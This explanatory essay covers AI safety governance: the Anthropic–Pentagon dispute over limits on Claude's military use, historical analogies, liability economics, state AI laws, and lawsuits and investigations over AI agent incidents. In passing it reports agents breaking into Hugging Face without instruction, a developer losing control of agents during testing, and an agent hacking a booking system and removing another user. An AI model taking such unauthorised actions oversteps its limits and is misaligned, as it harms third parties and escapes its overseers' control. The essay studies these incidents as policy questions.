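A company that supplies AI to an army can also set limits. Anthropic's terms for the US military have always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

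Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides how Claude is used. "Lawful" is also a loose limit because, although the general laws of war still apply, no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

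Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use a defence production law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk under two different laws.

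Courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second 2–1, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

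The appeals court's majority worried that a model with too many constraints might stop working during a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would breach its terms.

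Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents and gave them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an executive had questioned an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Lin also found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. This finding doesn't fully answer the majority, because training alone can cause a model to refuse an unexpected request. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and those tests could check for such refusals.

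Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

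Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its refusal is strong evidence that a company will sometimes give up money for a safety limit. But the Pentagon can buy from someone else, so the refusal is weak evidence that the limit will keep AI out of autonomous weapons.

However, other suppliers may set similar limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits from one company similar to those it punished another for demanding. The two cases may differ in the exact wording of the limits or in who gets to interpret them.

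MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court its ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that sees a rival lose billions over a contract term is less likely to insist on a similar term. But the Pentagon also has a point that an elected government should make military decisions. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

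### Blinding lasers and submarines

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 they added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing lasers that could blind. China and the United States later joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale since.

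Restraint failed with submarines. Under a 1936 agreement, a submarine generally had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To obey, the submarine had to surface, where the ship could fire at it or report its position by radio. Germany and the United States had both accepted the rule. Germany abandoned it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

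| | Blinding lasers | Submarines attacking merchant ships | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What obeying costs in battle | Little, because ordinary weapons work about as well | A great deal, because the submarine loses its main protection | Little for nuclear launch decisions, a great deal for missile defence |
| Whether others can see a breach | Often, from the weapon's design or the injuries | Yes, because ships sink | Rarely, because the same drone can fly with or without a pilot |
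| When governments agreed | Before wide use | After the First World War had shown the advantage of breaking the rule | Defensive systems are decades old, and the use of autonomous drones is growing |

Anyone could see that submarines were sinking ships without warning, so being able to detect breaches wasn't enough to save the rule against this. What countries had to give up to obey the rule seems to have mattered more. Two cases can't prove this, but it fits the Mechanize founders' claim that people can give up a technology when they have a good substitute.

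If restraint depends on how much a country must give up, a ban on all autonomous weapons would probably fail as the submarine rule did, because a navy that obeyed it could lose ships to missiles. A rule against letting software launch nuclear weapons has a better chance. A country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike doesn't need to retaliate within seconds, so it gives up little by leaving the decision to people. Rules for drones that hunt soldiers fall somewhere in between, and how much an army would give up depends partly on how well substitutes such as fibre-optic cables work.

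An army loses less by having to test autonomous weapons thoroughly than by giving them up, and it has its own reasons to test, since a faulty Patriot missile system can kill pilots on its own side. It has less reason to test for mistakes that kill foreign civilians, so an international rule could add the most there. But other governments would need to see test results that armies usually keep secret.

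## Can laws and liability make neglect too costly?

A government doesn't need a treaty to make organisations within its borders test their AI systems. It can fine those that skip required tests, or let victims sue for compensation. Whether either approach works depends on how much of the harm a careless organisation expects to pay for.

### When neglect pays

Suppose a firm can save $2 million by skipping a test, but skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $500 million of harm. That adds $5 million in expected harm, so the test is worth its price to society. The firm, however, weighs the $2 million against only the share of the harm it expects to pay for. It breaks even if that share is 40%. At 30%, neglect has an expected cost to the firm of $1.5 million, so it gains by skipping the test. At 50%, the expected cost is $2.5 million, so it loses.

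A negligent firm pays for the harm it causes only if victims discover the cause, sue and win. If each of these steps has a 70% chance, the firm expects to pay for about 34% of the harm, so neglect can still cost it less than adequate safety would.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court that knew the figures would probably call it unreasonable to skip a $2 million test that prevents $5 million of expected harm, so either rule could deter a firm from skipping it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while people disagree about what counts as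 reasonable AI safety practice.

### Harm that is too large or too hard to trace

A firm can't pay more than it has. If the firm in the example has only $150 million, its expected cost of skipping the test is $1.5 million even if courts always order it to pay in full, the same as if it were liable for 30% of the harm. Liability won't deter any firm with less than $200 million from skipping the test. It won't deter large companies either if the disaster is large enough, since a company worth $500 billion could pay for only a tenth of a $5 trillion disaster.

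Some harm is also hard to trace, such as a wrong dose that an agent entered in a patient's record. Courts could make up for this by raising damages. If victims trace only one accident in four to the firm, making it pay four times the harm would restore its full incentive to prevent accidents. But the firm would then need $2 billion to pay for a $500 million accident.

Liability also depends on the firm's estimate of the risk. If its managers wrongly believe that skipping the test adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an accident, they will skip it even if they expect to pay for all the damage.

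Compulsory insurance can help when a firm couldn't pay the damages itself. An insurer covering the full $500 million would charge about $5 million more if it knew that the firm had skipped the test, and the firm would have to pay that before any accident happened. But the insurer would have to find out whether the firm ran the test and estimate how much the test reduces expected losses, with little history of accidents to go on. A flaw in a model used by thousands of customers could also produce thousands of claims on the same day. According to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, insurers still have to decide whether conventional cyber policies adequately price losses from agents.

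Insurers, regulators and customers can learn from audits which safety work a firm has done. Licensing goes further because a regulator can refuse a licence before anyone is hurt, so it works even when the harm would be untraceable or too large for the firm to pay for. But the regulator has to know what to require, and careful firms bear the cost of applying as well as careless ones.

### Exploding steamboats

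The United States tried several of these methods on steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up just after leaving Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Its captain had let the steam pressure build up to show off the boat's speed.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The law relied heavily on liability. If a boiler burst and a victim sued, the court had to presume the owner had been negligent unless the owner showed otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years in prison. Owners also had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the law set no technical standard for a safe boiler, and the owner paid the inspector's $5 fee.

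Steamboat explosions killed about 270 people from 1825 to 1830, or roughly 45 a year, and about 625 from 1841 to 1848, or roughly 78 a year. There were many more boats by the 1840s, so the law may have done some good. But an explosion often destroyed both the evidence of what went wrong and the boat itself, which could be most of what its owner had.

Between December 1851 and July 1852, seven steamboat disasters killed nearly 700 people. In August Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger boats. It required federal inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and to limit the working pressure according to the boiler's size and the thickness of its iron. Inspectors also examined engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licences.

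About 50 steamboat explosions killed roughly 1,150 people on the Mississippi and other western rivers from 1848 to 1852. From 1854 to 1858, about 20 explosions killed roughly 220.

Historians disagree about how much of this fall was due to the law. John Burke gave it much of the credit in his 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. In the 1990s the economist Richard Langlois and two colleagues argued that steamboats had been getting safer relative to their traffic before 1852, as builders and engineers gained experience. The years just before the law were also unusually deadly, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Comparing the boats the law covered with freight boats and ferries, which it exempted until 1871, would be more informative than comparing years.

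Steamboats remained dangerous under the stricter law. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat had passed an inspection two weeks earlier. When a boiler then leaked, the captain accepted a quick patch because he would have lost a profitable load of passengers while waiting for a proper repair.

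### The rules for AI developers in December 2026

The main AI safety laws differ in when they apply, how much they can cost a company, and whom they bind.

| Law | Applies from | Largest fine | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Companies that supply the systems and organisations that use them |
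| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The same | Model developers |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits and safety frameworks from 1 January 2028 | The same as New York | The same |

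The EU's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14's rules on human oversight, come closest to the safety work that engineers recommend. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July.

The three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, or 15 days in California. The limit is 24 hours in all three states if people are in imminent danger.

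The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The $500 million accident in the example above would be too small unless it hurt that many people. The break-in at Hugging Face might not even have counted as a critical safety incident under Illinois's definition. It injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

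The fines are also small. If the skipped test had been part of the firm's published plan, a $1 million fine would leave the firm $1 million better off even if the state always caught it. A $3 million fine for a second violation would deter it only if the chance of paying was above 67%. The European maximum would deter it at a chance of roughly one in eight. Being caught can cost a firm more than the fine, because it gives victims evidence for their own lawsuits, although Illinois doesn't let private individuals sue under SB 315 itself.

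Illinois is the first state to require developers to undergo annual independent audits. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted report. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the law leaves the developer to write its own safety plan, so a developer could pass by following a weak plan. Steamboat inspectors had a similar problem in 1838, when they had to certify boilers without a standard to test them against.

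Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have both the technical expertise and the independence that Illinois requires. California has tried to develop the profession through SB 813, a 2026 law that sets up a voluntary framework for organisations that verify AI systems, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. A proposed federal law described by DLA Piper (2026) would have the national government license such auditors.

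### Rules for organisations that use agents

The three state laws don't cover a hospital that gives an agent control of its records, because the hospital didn't develop the model. The EU's rules for high-risk AI would apply to a European hospital if its agent fell into that category, which might depend on whether regulators treated the agent as a medical device.

California's other 2026 laws do apply to users, but only in particular fields. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A hospital would probably break that law by letting an agent change doses unsupervised, but probably not by letting it correct misspelled street names. From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will forbid employers to rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily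 on software will need a person to corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or interviews. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the courts may have to.

Liability law reaches much further. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. A new EU product liability directive covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for defective products without proving negligence, and courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive mainly affects suppliers, so a patient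 would need another legal basis to sue a hospital that had used sound software carelessly.

### Who is negligent when an agent breaks in?

Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person who lost their place might blame the user, the company that sold the agent or the developer of its model.

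Criminal law may not apply to anyone when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the agent's user may have intended only to book a class. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raise the same question of intent about the companies whose agents broke into other organisations during tests. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped for such cases.

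A company can be negligent even if nobody intended the break-in. Romano Law lists the facts that would matter: what permissions the agent had, whether it needed outside access, whether its safeguards were adequate, whether anyone could have anticipated its behaviour, and how quickly the company responded. These questions closely match the safety work described earlier, so a company that has done that work will usually have better answers. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may ask whether an organisation chose its supplier with reasonable care and whether the supplier warned it about the risks.

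Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have recently said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions. In court, a victim could cite such statements to argue that the company knew the danger, and the company could cite them to argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident. The second argument is much weaker if the company skipped a basic precaution, such as checking whether a test was connected to the internet.

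### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

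The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. "Losing control" could cover anything from an agent an engineer quickly stopped to a break-in that lasted days. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

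California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000, far too little to change OpenAI's behaviour. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

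The suit may discourage openness, because California relies partly on what OpenAI disclosed about its own agents. Other developers could decide it is safer to publish less. Mandatory incident reporting reduces this problem, because a developer that stays silent is then breaking the law.

### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations. In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

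The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without a new AI law. It could argue that a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceptively by exaggerating its safeguards. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it usually obtains an order and can fine the company for breaking it.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to describing agents as if they "break loose" with desires of their own. He argues that records of the incidents show the systems following the instructions they were given (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). That is hard to reconcile with METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody had told the agents to attack. But his conclusion that developers should be liable doesn't depend on this claim,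 because a company can be responsible for careless testing even if it never gave the harmful instruction. That responsibility could fall on a hospital as well as a developer. Zweifel-Keegan expects that organisations will need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company is supposed to monitor its models and keep them from accessing outside systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

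This list is sensible, and it is more demanding than Illinois's law in one respect, because the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls work. But the accord is voluntary, names no common auditor or testing method, and sets no penalty.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce voluntary commitments, since a company that publicly promises an independent audit and doesn't arrange one may be deceiving its customers. A company that makes no such commitment doesn't take on this risk.

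The White House later went further on security incidents. Its Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, said that reporting and fixing them is a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article mentions no penalty for companies that refuse and no way to check whether they comply.

### Objections to regulation

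Safety rules can delay useful systems. In 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that many of California's safety bills would limit people's access to AI (Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT maker touts how AI benefits Californians amid safety concerns* (2025)). Delay does harm if a system is already safer than people, as the Waymo calculation showed. But the three state laws don't require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, so they should cause much less delay than a licence would. Lawmakers can also narrow a rule that burdens harmless tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader version of SB 947 in 2025 because it covered "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025)). He signed the narrower version a year later.

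Rules can also favour large firms. A $2 million test is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The state laws reduce this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers from most duties. This protects competition, but the exempt firms are also the least able to pay for a serious accident. Compulsory insurance would address that problem more directly, though a small firm might struggle to find an insurer. Weak rules may not help small firms much either. National Law Review suggests that serious failures could erode public confidence in AI, a loss that established companies are better able to survive.

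Some in the industry argue that 50 different sets of state rules would handicap American companies against foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). So far, the states have largely copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Illinois will also accept compliance with any future federal rules it considers equivalent.

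These laws apply to foreign companies too, so a developer that moved abroad would still have to follow them if it kept operating its models in the three states. It could move its testing overseas, however, and the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests. California regulators would find it harder to inspect an overseas laboratory, though a California business could still try to sue if the developer's agents broke into its systems.

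## If neglect is likely, is safety work pointless?

Even with new laws, some organisations will probably go on neglecting safety. Some people conclude that there is no point in trying to prevent it:

1. Organisations will give AI systems control of consequential tasks, whatever anyone advises.
2. Many of those organisations will ignore safety work.

Therefore, safety work is pointless.

Likely neglect makes safety work pointless only if the work changes neither how many organisations adopt a safety measure nor how much harm follows. Someone could expect most hospitals to neglect safety and still think a good campaign would reduce the share that do from 80% to 60%.

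People with very different outlooks make this argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) says that some critical scholars of AI see reform as futile. In discussions of AI risk, Grace has heard that slowing AI down would only postpone everyone's death by a few years. She suspects that people who say such things treat partial success as failure, so a regulation seems worthless to them unless it stops every dangerous project. She admits that this may be unfair.

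Organisations may also adopt safety work long after they first ignore it. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to study why steamboat boilers exploded, and recommended testing them under pressure. Congress left such a test out of its 1838 law but required one in 1852.

### A strict measure and a cheap one

Suppose that 2% of operators have a serious accident each year. Measure A would cut an operator's risk to 1%, but it is expensive and only 20% adopt it. Measure B would cut the risk only to 1.5%, but it is cheap and 80% adopt it.

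| | Share who adopt it | Average accident rate | Accidents a year among 1,000 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | | 2% | 20 |
| Measure A | 20% | 1.8% | 18 |
| Measure B | 80% | 1.6% | 16 |

Measure A lowers the rate twice as much as B for each operator that adopts it, but 40% of operators would have to adopt A to match B's overall effect. Offering both could lower the average rate further. If 20% of operators adopted A and another 60% adopted B, it would fall to 1.5%.

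An engineer who expects neglect therefore has a reason to make safety measures cheaper and easier to use, as Anthropic tried to do with auto mode. The calculation assumes that the operators who adopt a measure are typical. If they were already the most careful, the measure would prevent fewer accidents than calculated.

With measure B, 16 accidents still happen, which can make the effort look futile. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He points out that people who would think it important to save one life can irrationally lose interest when millions of others remain in danger.

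### When a few careless operators are enough

Now suppose any one of ten operators can cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. Each careful operator has a 1% chance of causing it, and the operators' failures are independent. The table shows the total risk under two assumptions about how dangerous carelessness is.

| Risk from each careless operator | All ten careless | Eight careful, two careless | All ten careful |
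|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 77% | 10% |

If a careless operator has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, persuading eight of the ten to be careful achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction in risk. If the chance is 50%, persuading the same eight achieves only a quarter, because each of the other two still has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. The futility argument has force in that case, although few people would call reducing the risk from 99.9% to 77% pointless.

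Most accidents with AI agents resemble the first example more than the second. A careless hospital mainly harms its own patients, so each hospital that improves prevents some harm whatever the others do. The second example is closer to the loss-of-control argument if a single escaped system could do worldwide damage, though nobody knows the real probabilities.

Safety work can also make careless operators less dangerous. A model's developer might build in a safeguard that protects even customers who never think about safety. If the safeguard cut the risk each careless operator poses from 50% to 25%, the total risk with two careless operators would fall from 77% to 48%.

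Grace explored a similar effect in a simple model of a race between a developer and a rival that does no safety work. In one version, the developer has a 50% chance of winning if it ignores safety and no chance if it puts everything into safety. Its safety research helps the rival half as much as it would help the developer itself. In the model, the developer should still put everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a 50% chance of winning without precautions. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and the result holds only if the rival uses the research.

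### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Someone who helps build a dangerous system may say that refusing would change nothing, because somebody else would build it. Barnett and colleagues say this about systems that fully replace human workers. In their view, people can only hasten these systems or wait for others to build them. In a 2023 TIME essay, Grace described a version of the argument that appeals to people worried about AI, which is that less responsible developers will sprint ahead if careful ones don't.

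Grace's version conflicts with the futility argument, because who builds the system matters only if a responsible developer's precautions make a difference. It also assumes that the careful developer takes a careless one's place. If ten careless operators each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, replacing one of them with a careful operator whose chance is 1% lowers the total risk from 18.3% to 17.5%. If the careful operator joins as an eleventh, the total risk rises to 19.1%.

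Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Smilansky (2012) counts Glover's paper as one of two seminal discussions of such reasoning. Glover accepts that the scientist may be right that someone else would take the job, but argues that refusing can still have good effects. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, influence colleagues, and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do little good by refusing.

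The assumption that someone else will do the work is often only partly true. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, notes that a skilled job often goes unfilled when someone turns it down. If there is a 30% chance of that, refusing prevents 30% of the work on average. Drago argues that talented AI researchers are especially scarce, and points to the enormous sums Meta has reportedly offered individuals. This scarcity shows that one researcher can matter to a company, but it is weaker evidence that one company matters to the industry when its rivals are only a few months behind.

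Even if someone else builds the system, refusing to build it may delay its arrival. Barnett and colleagues accept this, since they want to hasten automation and say that delay would postpone medical cures. A six-month delay could also give researchers time to find a serious flaw. The claim that refusing changes nothing is therefore wrong, but that doesn't settle whether refusing is right.

Some effects are less direct. Andy Matuschak, who invents software interfaces, accepts in *Ethics of AI-based invention* that avoiding AI would make little direct difference. But young designers look up to him, and others copy his inventions without necessarily sharing his ethics. If he used AI, he could help normalize it and attract investment to it.

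A different objection, based on complicity, is that taking part in something harmful can be wrong even if the harm would happen anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit answers that they killed him together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that does harm. Two developers who each neglect safety because the other does could be in a similar position.

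Glover is more sceptical of people who refuse for the sake of their own integrity. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks the visitor would be wrong to refuse on those grounds. A careful developer might similarly argue that it should stay in the race to prevent a disaster, but it can only guess that this would work, whereas the visitor knows that 19 people will live.

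*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers bear some responsibility for how others use their systems if they could reasonably have foreseen those uses, even if they didn't intend them. It adds that taking steps to make those uses less likely might absolve them. By that standard, a developer who predicts that customers will neglect safety has a stronger duty to guard against it.

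In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith applies the replaceability argument to his own career. He sees at least a 10% chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The only viable justification, in his view, is that someone else may develop it anyway. He joined Anthropic because he thought he could help there, and because he thinks a leading developer can do unusual good by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

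One commenter replied that the essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Carlsmith is wary of relying on the company to do good when this would seriously damage its business. His case is therefore stronger for the safety work he can do himself than for the company's decision to keep building more capable models.

### Can predictions of neglect make it more likely?

In the two-developer game described earlier, a prediction of neglect can by itself cause neglect. When the risk from a careless winner is 30%, a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 33% likely to be careful. Suppose each developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to be careful, and then a respected forecaster persuades both that the chance is only 20%. Both become careless, and the forecast comes true. If the risk were 10% or 60%, the forecast would change nothing,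 because neither developer's best choice would depend on its rival's.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way outside such games. In 2006 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues reported an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossilised wood. People stole about 8% of the pieces the researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when a sign just asked them not to take any. Companies have lawyers and competitors, so they may not respond as tourists do, but executives also look to others to judge what is acceptable.

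Talk of a race with China may have a similar effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that an AI race makes technical precautions less likely, even if the race is only a story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence has been created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the claim takes hold.

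Politicians already use the race to argue against regulation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). For example, it quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But politicians may sincerely believe in the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of private briefings in which senior officials under President Biden said their moves were meant to stay ahead of China. It also quotes the view that the real race is mainly between American companies, which would feel pressure to cut corners even if nobody mentioned China.

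Predicting neglect can also make it less likely. Glover notes that if many people stop voting because one vote rarely matters, thoughtful people will notice and have more reason to vote. Similarly, a warning that companies are neglecting safety could lead customers or governments to act. Forecasters therefore don't need to hide their predictions, but they can reduce the damage those predictions do by also naming careful companies, since rivals may need assurance that others are being careful.

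### From neglect to binding limits

If organisations will ignore voluntary safety work, governments have more reason to make it compulsory, or to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems.

Companies might benefit from such rules too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that competition leads them all to invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay roughly the same. A rule that binds every company would let them invest more in safety without falling behind.

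The example with ten operators shows how much such rules could add. Suppose eight operators are careful voluntarily and the other two each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making both careful would reduce the total risk from 77% to 10%. If regulators made only one of them careful, the risk would still be 54%.

However, care may not be enough. If each careful operator had a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk from ten of them would be 65%. The case for not building such systems would then be much stronger than the case for better tests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a future in which extremely dangerous systems either don't exist or are controlled by a democratically accountable body. Carlsmith wants coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence until researchers understand far better how to do so safely.

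Organisations that ignore safety advice may also ignore safety laws, depending on why they ignore the advice. A company that cuts tests only because its rivals do has a reason to welcome a rule that binds them all. One that doesn't know about a danger can learn about it from an inspector. But a company that thinks the danger is imaginary, and can hide its work, will probably try to evade the rule.

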